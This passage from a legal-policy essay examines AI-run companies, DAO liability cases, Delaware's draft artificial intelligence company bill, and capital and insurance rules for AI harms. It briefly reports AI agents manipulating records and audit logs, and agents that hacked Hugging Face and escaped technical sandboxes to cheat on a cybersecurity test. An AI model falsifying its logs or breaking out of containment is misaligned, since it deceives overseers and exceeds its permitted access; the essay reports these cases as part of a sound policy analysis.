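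Brensing describes a pilot with a Cypriot company as still under development. A human would have ultimate control of the AI-managed company, so the pilot would not test Bayern's theory. The plan gives the holding company "ultimate legal liability", but this is less protective than it sounds because the holding company is also a limited company. Brensing relies on courts to pierce the veil if somebody abuses the structure, and Tom would have to get through two companies to reach anyone's savings. The plan does not set a minimum amount of money that either company must hold.

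It is hard to say whether a fully ownerless AI company already exists. Reyes wrote in 2021 that new technology was enabling "nearly real-life versions" of Personless Corporation, but neither she nor the other writers discussed here document a company that software runs with no human owner or manager. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an LLC whose only member was its twin would look like any other on Delaware's register.

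### What happens when nobody registers a company

Some groups have tried to run a business through software without forming a company. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Despite the name, most DAOs depend on people who hold their tokens to vote on what to do, and courts have been willing to hold those voters responsible.

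Ooki DAO ran a platform for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. A company operated the platform until 2021, when the founders handed control to the DAO and told users that this would help it withstand regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unlicensed exchange. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the regulator delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued even though it never registered. The DAO did not defend itself, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

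That judgment was against the DAO, but the regulator had already settled with the founders and their old company for $250,000. In the settlement order, the regulator said that anyone who voted with Ooki tokens was a member of the association and personally liable for its debts. One of the regulator's commissioners objected that this would punish people for voting, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

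Lido DAO lets people pool their holdings of the cryptocurrency ether to earn rewards. In *Samuels v Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, alleged that it had sold them without the registration that securities law requires. The defence argued that Lido was software and could not be sued. In November 2024 a federal judge in California held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership. Under California law, people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without meaning to, and each partner is liable for all of its debts. The judge let the claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run Lido, and dismissed those against a fourth whose involvement was less clear. This early ruling allowed the case to go ahead but did not decide whether the firms owed anything.

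Tom might therefore be better off if Nora and some friends had run the robots through an unregistered DAO. He could have tried to collect the whole $400,000 from any partner who could pay. An unregistered program with no voters or owners would have no partners, so he would have to look for the people who built it or started it.

Wyoming offers DAOs a way to avoid this exposure. In 2021 it brought them under its LLC law, as *Wyoming's DAO Statutes* (2023) describes. The founders file articles stating that the company is a DAO, appoint a registered agent, identify the programs it uses and state how far software will manage it. In return, the members get limited liability. A DAO that takes no action and approves no proposal for a year dissolves. In 2024 Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit DAOs, which need at least 100 members.

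*BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a Brooklyn Law School clinic's work on whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold a membership interest in one. Under ordinary LLC law a member has to be a person, so the AI would probably need its own company to join through. Wyoming lets software do much of the managing, but the statute protects the DAO's members, so Tom could no longer treat them as partners. He would get a name, an address for legal papers and a claim against whatever the DAO owned.

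## What would Delaware's proposed AI company require, and who would pay for its harms?

Bayern's method produces a company that software runs and nobody owns. Delaware has drafted a bill for an artificial intelligence company (AIC), which software would also run but which must always have exactly one owner. An AIC would be a legal person, and its owner would have a liability shield.

### How far the bill has got

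A July 2025 resolution gave Delaware's AI Commission, an official advisory body, until January 2026 to draft legislation on AI agents, according to Delaware News (2025). In June 2026, the Commission's subcommittee proposed a bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), whose text is dated 2 June. Its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, according to Spotlight Delaware. Chapter 80 sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state may relax some of its rules, and chapter 81 creates the AIC.

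No legislator has introduced the bill yet. Its heading names the 153rd General Assembly, but that session ended on 1 July (Delaware Public Media, *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference*, 2026), so a sponsor would have to introduce it in the next one, which meets in January 2027. In late October the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it on (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026). On 19 November, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still linked to the June text, and the state does not seem to have published a later one. The bill needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

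### Getting permission

Unlike an LLC, an AIC would first need approval from a Sandbox Committee with ten voting members (§ 8002). The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two other members. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience. The Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would hold the remaining seats. Giving the Chief Justice a seat is odd, because his court might later hear appeals involving companies he had helped approve.

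Only an entity organised under Delaware law could apply (§ 8005(b)), and a human being does not count as an entity. Chapter 81 would let an individual own an AIC, but that chapter is subject to the sandbox rules. Nora would therefore have to form an ordinary company first and have it own the AIC. Two layers of limited liability would then protect her savings from claims by anyone the AIC injured.

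The applicant would describe the business it wants to test, the risks to its trading partners and the public, and its plan for winding the test down. It would also list every state rule it wants to be exempt from. The agency that administers a rule could refuse the exemption, and all criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply (§§ 8003(d), 8006(d)). Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not foresee which exemptions applicants would want.

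The Committee would normally have 30 days to decide and could extend that by another 30. It would consider whether the applicant understands what it is testing and has a sufficient plan to monitor and stop it "while ensuring that a counterparty is protected from a test's failure" (§ 8006(e)). A counterparty is a business or other organisation that deals with the AIC. Applicants would also have to describe the risks to everyone else, but the draft does not make protecting everyone else a condition of approval.

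### Owner, purpose and capital

An AIC must have one member (its owner), and it dissolves if it has none (§§ 81-401, 81-601). Its public certificate must name the member, which an LLC's need not do. These rules exclude Bayern's memberless company. The draft also bars one AIC from owning another, so Nora could not simply pair two of them. But the member may be a Delaware LLC, and the draft does not expressly stop the AIC from owning that LLC. Somebody might try to rebuild the circular arrangement this way, although the state could end the test if it found out.

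The certificate must also contain a reasonably detailed statement of the AIC's purpose, and the company has power to act only within that purpose (§ 81-204). The purpose can be anything lawful except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would do this in the real world.

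Like an LLC, an AIC needs a registered agent. The agent must already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs (§ 81-109), which should keep out agents that exist only to serve AI-run companies. The AIC must give the agent the contact details of a human who represents the member.

The capital test is much stricter than anything Nora faced when she formed Quayside. Under § 81-102(1), an AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets all of these conditions:

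- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a "minimum capital amount".
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash.

An AIC's liabilities would include contingent ones, such as a possible award in a pending lawsuit. The member would have to put in enough cash at the start to meet the test, and add more whenever the AIC would otherwise fail it (§ 81-402). Unlike a German GmbH, an AIC could not spend its required minimum on robots. It also could not pay its member anything that would leave it below that minimum (§ 81-407).

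### Records, disclosure and shutdown

The AI agent must document any action it takes in a signed record (§ 81-301(c)), and the member must keep the business's records for at least two years after its participation ends. The records' value depends on whether the agent writes them honestly. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cites recent reports of agents that manipulated records and audit logs, and asks how anybody could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

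Some accounts of the bill mention further safeguards that the June text does not require, though the Committee could add them by rule. State representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken describes limits built into the AI agent, which the agent would have to check before acting. A missing log would not by itself make the member liable for the AIC's debts (§ 81-303(b)).

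During the trial, an AIC may test its business only with counterparties, a term that excludes individuals (§§ 8001, 8007(b)). Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages the stock and hires staff. An AIC could not run such a shop during the trial because the shoppers are individuals. But it could use robots to deliver parcels for other businesses, and those robots would still pass people on the pavement.

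Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has a liability shield, when the test will end and where to complain (§ 8008). It must also say that Delaware does not endorse the business. A counterparty that goes ahead with the deal accepts that only the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can hear disputes about it.

The applicant would have to swear that it is technically and operationally able to terminate the AI agent (§ 8005(c)(10)), but would not have to demonstrate it. The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to believe the member was breaking the rules or harming Delaware's residents, or was about to do either (§ 8009(e)). If an AIC lost its AI agent but kept its permission, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within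 30 days.

Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox must open within six months of the bill's enactment and closes 30 months after it opens, so a business that wanted the full 24 months would have to enter during the sandbox's first six months. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it.

Section 81-604 gives some claimants three years to sue a dissolved AIC, so their claims could outlast the Act. The draft has no rule for what happens to those claims, or to the AIC's property, once the Act expires, though other Delaware law might preserve them.

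### When the member is liable

Like the owner of an LLC, the member of an AIC has a liability shield (§ 81-303(a)). If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it caused the harm, section 81-303(c) also prevents an injured person from arguing that the AIC was merely the member's tool or legal agent.

Even with adequate capital, a member loses the shield if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose (§ 81-303(d)). The draft's definition of a willful violation is surprisingly broad and includes cases where someone merely should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. If Nora's company had the robots exceed the legal speed limit because nobody had looked it up, the company might well be liable.

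The draft is less clear about what happens if the AIC had too little capital. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which introduced the plan to a national audience, treats this as a straightforward exception to the shield. John Nay is one of the two scholars who saw AI-run LLCs as an opportunity, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. But the draft itself only removes the protection of § 81-303(c), so a claimant would apparently still have to prove that the AIC was the member's tool or agent. That is probably easier than ordinary veil piercing, since the legislature would have singled out lack of capital as the fact that matters.

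Other law still applies to the member's own conduct (§ 81-302(c)). If the member carelessly chose unsafe software, the injured person could sue the member for negligence, however much capital the AIC had.

The draft also addresses how to prove what a program knew or intended. Under § 81-103, courts would presume that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. A modern language model can derive a great deal from its training, so an AIC would have difficulty claiming not to know about a well-known safety warning. The draft does not explain what evidence would rebut these presumptions. A Delaware statute also could not change the intent requirement in federal hacking law.

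The presumptions apply to the AIC and its AI agent but not to the member. They would help a claimant win against the company, but the company would have no more money to pay the claim. Presumed intent could make damages harder to collect, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the insured intended.

### An invented accident

Suppose Nora forms an ordinary LLC called Holdings, which becomes the sole member of Quayside AIC. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital amount at $250,000, and Quayside has $400,000 in assets and no debts. One of its robots hits a cyclist, Maya, while delivering parcels for a chain of shops, and a court orders Quayside to pay her $5 million. The people, companies and figures in this example are invented.

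In the first case, the $400,000 was all in cash, so Quayside had more than its minimum, both in total and in cash. If the court accepts that this was enough capital for a delivery business, Holdings is protected. Maya then collects $400,000 from Quayside and bears the other $4.6 million, unless she can show that Holdings was negligent or that one of the exceptions applies.

She would dispute whether $400,000 was sufficient. The draft does not define "sufficient", so a judge would have to decide after the accident how much money a robot delivery company should have had. Judge Keating's proposal in *Walkovszky* would have given judges much the same task, but under the draft the legislature would assign it to them.

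If Quayside instead had $100,000 in cash and $300,000 in robots, it would own just as much as before but fail the cash requirement, so Holdings would lose the protection of § 81-303(c). If Maya proved that Quayside was Holdings' tool, Holdings would owe her the whole $5 million, but how much she received would depend on what Holdings owned. The table ignores legal costs and assumes the robots sell for their full value.

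| Outcome in court | Maya receives if Holdings has $600,000 | Maya receives if Holdings has $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Quayside had adequate capital and the shield holds | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Quayside lacked adequate capital and Holdings is liable | $1 million | $5 million |
| Quayside had adequate capital, but the court makes Holdings top it up after the accident | $1 million | $5 million |

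### The duty that may undo the shield

The table's last row comes from §§ 81-402 and 81-403. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and a creditor may enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. After the accident, Quayside has $400,000 and owes Maya $5 million. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need assets of more than $5.25 million, which is the debt plus the $250,000 minimum. Read literally, the draft obliges Holdings to contribute more than $4.85 million and lets Maya, who is now a creditor, sue to enforce this. With that money, Quayside could pay her in full.

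This reading is formally consistent with the shield, because section 81-303 protects Holdings from Quayside's debts, and the duty to contribute is Holdings' own debt to Quayside. But the shield would be nearly useless to the member if it did not apply whenever the company could not pay. Courts generally try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another pointless. Section 81-303(c) also includes a test of whether the AIC had enough capital at the time of the harmful act, which would hardly matter if the member always had to make up the shortfall later. A judge might therefore decide that the duty covers only the ordinary needs of the business.

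Existing LLC law offers limited guidance. In one Delaware case, an unpaid lender sued a company's co-founder under a statute that lets creditors enforce a member's obligation to contribute capital. The co-founder had never made the contribution that the LLC agreement required. An AIC member's duty would instead come from the AIC statute and would have no upper limit.

A member might also try to escape the duty by dissolving the AIC right after an accident, then arguing that there was no longer a company to keep capitalised. Under the draft, a member's own dissolution does not excuse it from contributing, but there is no such rule for the AIC's dissolution. Maya could answer that the duty arose when the accident happened.

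A reimbursement provision makes Maya's position worse. An AIC must cover what its member incurs in lawsuits over its role as member, unless the claim arises from an improper payout or from the member's disloyalty or carelessness towards the AIC (§ 81-704). Fraud and failure to contribute capital are not separate exceptions. If Maya won against Holdings, Holdings might claim the money back from Quayside and compete with her for the same $400,000. Quayside could also spend part of that sum on Holdings's legal fees during the case.

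The drafters could settle most of this in a few sentences. If they want the member to cover any shortfall, they should drop the shield for people like Maya. If they would rather keep the shield, they should state a cap on contributions, so that the Committee knows how much money each company it admits can draw on.

### How much money would stand behind an AIC?

The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital at any amount, whether $10,000 or $10 million. She would not have to set a higher figure for more dangerous businesses. She would have some reason to keep it low, because she is responsible for attracting companies to Delaware, and company taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue. At a meeting in June, Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Each AIC would pay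 $1,000 a year, compared with $400 for an LLC.

The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. Fasken asks whether the bill should require both, and who would pay if an AIC caused more damage than it could cover.

Nora could not apply through an empty LLC, because an applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised itself (§ 8005(c)(9)). But it must prove this only when it applies, and the continuing duty covers the AIC's capital, not the member's. Once the Committee had approved the test, Holdings could pay its spare cash to Nora within the ordinary limits on LLC payouts. Holdings might then have almost nothing left by the time of the accident, and Maya would gain little even if a court read the duty to contribute literally. The draft allows the Committee to prevent this by making the member's own capital a continuing condition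 of approval, but does not require it to.

### What Maya could find out

A shop that hires Quayside would receive the disclosures, but Maya, an involuntary creditor, would not. After the accident, she could look up Quayside's certificate and learn that Holdings owns it. Holdings is an LLC, so its certificate doesn't have to mention Nora.

State officials would know much more, because their files would contain the company's risk assessment, its reports of adverse events and any past sanctions against its key staff. The draft exempts these files from Delaware's freedom of information law (§ 8011). Officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but the list does not include injured people. Maya could presumably obtain Quayside's own copies once she had sued. A journalist or neighbour checking whether the robots had already hit somebody could not get the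 state's files.

She might also have to sue in the Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury. The draft gives that court exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute "in connection with a transaction" of the kind being tested (§ 8008(c)(3)), and does not limit this to disputes between the parties to the transaction. Quayside could argue that a claim over an accident during a delivery qualifies.

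Nobody could appeal against the Committee's decisions to admit or reject an applicant, or to end a test. This would help the state act quickly, because a company could not keep a dangerous agent running through months of litigation. But it would also prevent a rejected applicant or a worried neighbour from asking a judge to review the Committee's reasons.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the trial will leave legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate". The Committee must publish a final report, but it isn't due until six months after the last test ends. If the sandbox opens on the latest permitted date and a test runs until the sandbox closes, the Act that requires the report will expire the day the test ends, six months before the report is due.

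### The case for the bill

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez start from Nay's earlier argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company alone. They think a ban would fail, and that unless the United States offers such businesses a legal form that holds them accountable, they would move offshore or onto anonymous networks where no court could reach them. They repeat Nay's point that a company gives claimants a definite party to sue, and add that people objected to the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation before adopting them widely.

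Nay has a commercial interest in the plan. He founded and runs Norm Ai, which sells legal compliance software and, according to the article, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that the official who would run the scheme wrote the article with the founder whose firm helped to design it. Delaware paid the firm $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media, though Nay does not sit on the subcommittee. The state declined to answer WHYY's questions about the relationship (*'Not putting brakes on'*).

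The draft does not require anybody to use an AIC, which weakens the argument about moving offshore. If Nay is right about existing law, Nora could let software run an ordinary LLC, which has no capital test, no duty to record every action and a lower annual tax. The people most likely to hide from regulators would have the least reason to apply. Officials might still learn something from the sandbox about how the more careful businesses work.

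Unlike an LLC, the AIC offers its member exemptions from state rules and a promise, in § 81-303(c), that courts will not treat the company as the member's tool or agent if it has enough capital. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. This is hard to reconcile with Patibanda-Sanchez's remark, quoted by WHYY, that "We're not trying to shield liability" but to define where it lands.

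Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because more businesses form there than anywhere else. That is a good reason for Delaware to study AI-run companies, but it does not show that this bill divides the losses fairly. Callahan argues that AI agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when things go wrong. He gave the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving agents access to its trading platforms. But under the ordinary rules, a bank that uses its own agent is the obvious defendant, and it has far more money than a new AIC would.

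### The objections

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". If a large company runs an AI agent itself, it risks all of its assets if the agent causes harm. If it puts the agent in an AIC with $400,000, it may risk only that amount. It could already use a subsidiary in this way, but the bill would make the result more certain for the owner. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. His criticism is fair if courts ignore the duty to top up capital, but if they enforce it literally, the member of an AIC would have less protection than the member of an LLC.

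Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might do. He hoped officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox, but saw nothing in the proposal to show that they would. The draft lets the Committee refuse such businesses, but banking is the only one it names as too dangerous to test.

State representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, thinks the shield will "encourage riskier models to be used". He told Delaware Public Media that much of the drafting came before the public learned of recent security breaches by AI agents. In July 2026, for example, a group of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Callahan replies that those agents escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware proposes a legal one. He compares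 the technical sandbox to a firewall and the legal one to a fire code, which nobody scraps when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is reasonable, but the draft relies on a technical safeguard, the member's ability to switch off its agent. Norm Ai concedes in its own background paper that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable" in all situations.

### The letter from Congress

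On 26 October 2026 James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, with concerns that the plan "could be used to protect powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to shut out competitors, and criticised the secrecy around the partnership with Norm Ai. He asked for documents since January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, by 9 November.

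Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Three days later, the governor questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him just before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Neither side seems to have published a formal reply since. Comer's inquiry may not continue, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Burns, who will have a vote if the bill reaches Delaware's House, said that concern about AI is not partisan. But he fears that the federal government might take over company law, which could end the business that brings Delaware a third of its revenue.

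## Can capital and insurance rules make an AI company pay for the harm it does?

Delaware's draft lets the owner of an AIC keep the liability shield if the company holds enough capital, but lets an official set the minimum. The company can use this capital to pay people it injures. The capital also gives the owner something to lose, and therefore a reason to prevent accidents.

### How much an owner must stand to lose

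The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can take. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the expected cost to such a person as:

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

Here x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, h is the harm, and y is everything the person can lose. min(y, h) is the smaller of y and h. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h, because victims bear whatever the person cannot pay.

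Suppose Quayside now has a large fleet, and there is a 2% chance each year that one of its robots will cause a crash costing $10 million, for which Quayside would be liable. Better sensors would cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. They would reduce the expected harm by 1.5% of $10 million, or $150,000, so they are worth buying. But if Quayside has only $1 million and the shield protects Nora from paying the rest, the sensors save her only 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000, so she has no financial reason to buy them.

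The sensors are worth buying only if 1.5% of what Nora can lose exceeds $100,000, so Nora must stand to lose more than about $6.67 million ($100,000 / 0.015). Quayside therefore does not need the full $10 million for Nora to take this precaution, but if it held only $6.67 million and the crash happened anyway, its victims would be about $3.33 million short.

Nora needs less at stake for the sensors to be worth buying if Quayside is liable only for negligence and a court would accept them as reasonable care. Buying them then removes her liability, which saves her 2% of what she can lose. That saving exceeds $100,000 once she has more than $5 million at stake. Shavell concluded that a shortage of assets reduces safety less under a negligence rule. But under that rule, Tom gets nothing if the company was careful.

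Low capital can also encourage people to start businesses that do more harm than good. If Nora has $1 million at stake and no sensors, her expected liability is $20,000 a year, while the expected harm is $200,000. A business that earned $50,000 a year before paying for accidents would look profitable to her.

This reasoning assumes that whoever runs the company weighs costs against benefits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that incentives and selection would turn AI-controlled corporations into lasting entities that have coherent goals and respond rationally to liability. If so, LoPucki was too pessimistic about deterring them. But a rational company with only $1 million to lose would still skip the sensors, just as Nora would. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether AI agents with no human owner should have to hold assets, much as banks must hold capital, so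 that they have something to lose if they behave badly.

### The cost of a high minimum

A legislature could require every robot delivery company to hold $6.67 million, but Shavell objects that an asset requirement also excludes some people whose activities are worthwhile. Suppose a firm with $500,000 in assets would produce benefits of $300,000 a year. Even without sensors, its expected harm is $200,000, so the public is better off if it operates, but the rule would forbid it. In his model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm, because a slightly lower requirement allows more useful businesses to operate, and those businesses still have almost the right incentives.

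Whoever sets the figure must also estimate how likely accidents are, how much harm they would do and what precautions cost, which is difficult for new software. Capital helps victims only if they can collect it. Quayside's bank collected before Tom because its loan was secured. A legislature could rank accident victims ahead of lenders, as maritime law generally does after a collision. This change would give lenders a reason to ask about sensors.

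### Splitting one company into ten

Suppose Quayside has $10 million, so Nora would buy the sensors. She then splits Quayside into ten companies, each with a tenth of the robots and $1 million. Together they still hold $10 million, but the victims of a crash can collect at most $1 million, because they can collect only from the company whose robot caused it.

Each company faces a 0.2% chance of a crash. Sensors for its share of the fleet would cost $10,000 and cut the chance to 0.05%, which saves the company an average of $1,500 (0.15% of $1 million). Across all ten companies, Nora would spend $100,000 to save $15,000, just as if she had owned one company with $1 million.

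In *Walkovszky*, Carlton similarly split his taxis among several companies, but software could make the paperwork far cheaper. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues in *Personhood for AI Entities* that people can create AI entities at almost no cost, so capital requirements for each entity lose their force (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Owners do not need a separate company for every unit, because putting a few in each company preserves most of their protection from liability.

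The problem is worst when the required capital rises with the size of the business, since ten small companies then need no more in total than one large one. A flat minimum is harder to avoid, because each of the ten companies would have to meet it. But a minimum high enough to make a big fleet safe would exclude a firm with two robots. Delaware's draft applies its capital test to each AIC separately.

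### One defect in a thousand companies

Many AI companies may also run on the same underlying model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident each year. If the accidents are unrelated, about ten happen each year, and an insurer can plan to pay around $10 million a year. If they all come from the same defect in that model, each year there is a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of 1,000 at once, costing $1 billion. The average cost is the same, but an insurer putting aside $10 million a year would need a century to save enough.

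A model's developer is often in the best position to prevent a shared defect, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm such defects cause. Zucca compares this to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells claims on them to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who had no chance to price the risk.

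Securitisation rules require someone on the lending side to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca calculates that a developer would need to keep nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm. The 5% rule serves a different purpose, according to the Legal Theory Blog abstract, so the comparison shows only how far the proposal is from existing practice.

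Zucca also criticises capital rules that aim only to keep companies solvent, such as the 99.5% standard in insurance regulation. That standard requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have no more than a 0.5% chance of running out within a year. Suppose lawmakers applied it to a developer whose model runs 1,000 companies. Ordinary accidents have less than a 0.1% chance of costing more than $50 million in a year. A shared failure would cost $1 billion and has a 0.4% chance of happening in a year. The chance of losses above $50 million is therefore under 0.5%, so the developer can meet the standard with $50 million in capital, which is too little to cover a shared failure.

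If the developer spent $1 million a year on testing, it could halve the chance of the shared failure, to 0.2%, and reduce the expected harm by $2 million. But the required capital would stay at $50 million, and if that is all the developer can lose, the testing would save it only $100,000. If the chance had started at 0.6%, the developer would have needed $1 billion in capital. It would then have had a strong reason to reduce the chance to 0.4%, but little reason to go further.

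### Zucca's remedies

Zucca would add together the liability of all entities under common control. Developers would be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and would have to hold capital to pay for it. Regulators would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

If the law added the companies' liability together, the victims of a crash could claim against all ten, so $10 million would be at stake again and Nora would buy the sensors. Her house and savings would still be safe, which makes this milder than veil piercing. However, claimants would have to prove common control, and they may not be able to find out who owns the companies. A test based on ownership would also miss Bayern's companies, which have no human owner but follow the same program. To cover them, the law would have to treat shared software as a form of control.

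Developer liability would reach companies with far more money than a new AIC. But courts would have to separate defects in a model from mistakes in how a business set it up. The rule would also be hard to enforce against the developer of a freely downloadable model, who may be abroad and cannot recall the copies. A large enough disaster could exhaust even the biggest developers' funds. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put these companies' potential liabilities at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars.

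### When compulsory insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can provide money for victims without requiring each company to hold that money itself. But companies with little capital have little reason to buy enough insurance. Without sensors, a fair premium to cover the $10 million crash in full would be $200,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses. If Nora is uninsured and has $1 million at stake, she expects to lose only $20,000 a year. The other $180,000 of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so she would probably buy full cover only if the law required it.

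Whether compulsory insurance makes the robots safer depends on what the insurer can check. If it can check whether the robots have the sensors, it will charge Nora $50,000 with them and $200,000 without, so she saves $150,000 on premiums by spending $100,000 on sensors. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and buying the sensors only adds to her costs. Shavell concludes that a minimum asset requirement may be better than compulsory insurance in that case.

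| Quayside's position | Nora's expected yearly cost without sensors | Her expected yearly cost with sensors | Does she buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with $10 million | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| One company with $1 million | $20,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Ten companies with $1 million each | $20,000 | $105,000 | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check for sensors | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
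| Full insurance, but the insurer cannot check | $200,000 | $300,000 | No |

### What insurers can check

AI agents are harder to inspect than sensors. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that insurers can still learn a lot about them by testing an agent's performance, hiring specialists to attack it, and auditing the company's safeguards. With help from the model's provider, insurers could also track how much the company uses the agent. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also tries to estimate losses, based on an agent's observed behaviour, where a business uses it, and what the business's customers stand to lose.

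Insurers have improved safety in other fields. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers and anaesthetists pooled their data on malpractice claims from the 1970s, and how insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, although the insurers were not the only cause. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up. Their forecast that a business could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 depends on insurers cooperating much more than they do now.

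Some insurers already test a company's AI before selling a policy. Armilla, a specialist firm, examines a client's models for weaknesses and checks its risk management against international standards, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla declines to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health.

Shared defects are a much bigger obstacle. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Many businesses keep a second provider as a backup, which helps if a model stops working but not if it has already injured people. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It treats the failure of a widely used model as the only truly new problem for insurers. The comparison relies on what insurers say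 publicly, and actual contracts may differ.

AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. To manage this risk, insurers now exclude large failures at model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. A company could therefore be properly insured and still have no cover for the kind of failure that worries Zucca most.

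For the largest disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a fund shared among AI developers, like the one American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Governments would cover losses beyond what the fund could pay. This government cover would help victims, but it would weaken developers' incentives to prevent disasters unless each developer paid a price for it that reflected its own risk.

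### What insurers have done about AI

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent cover. In 2025 and 2026, some insurers began to cover AI explicitly, while others began to exclude it.

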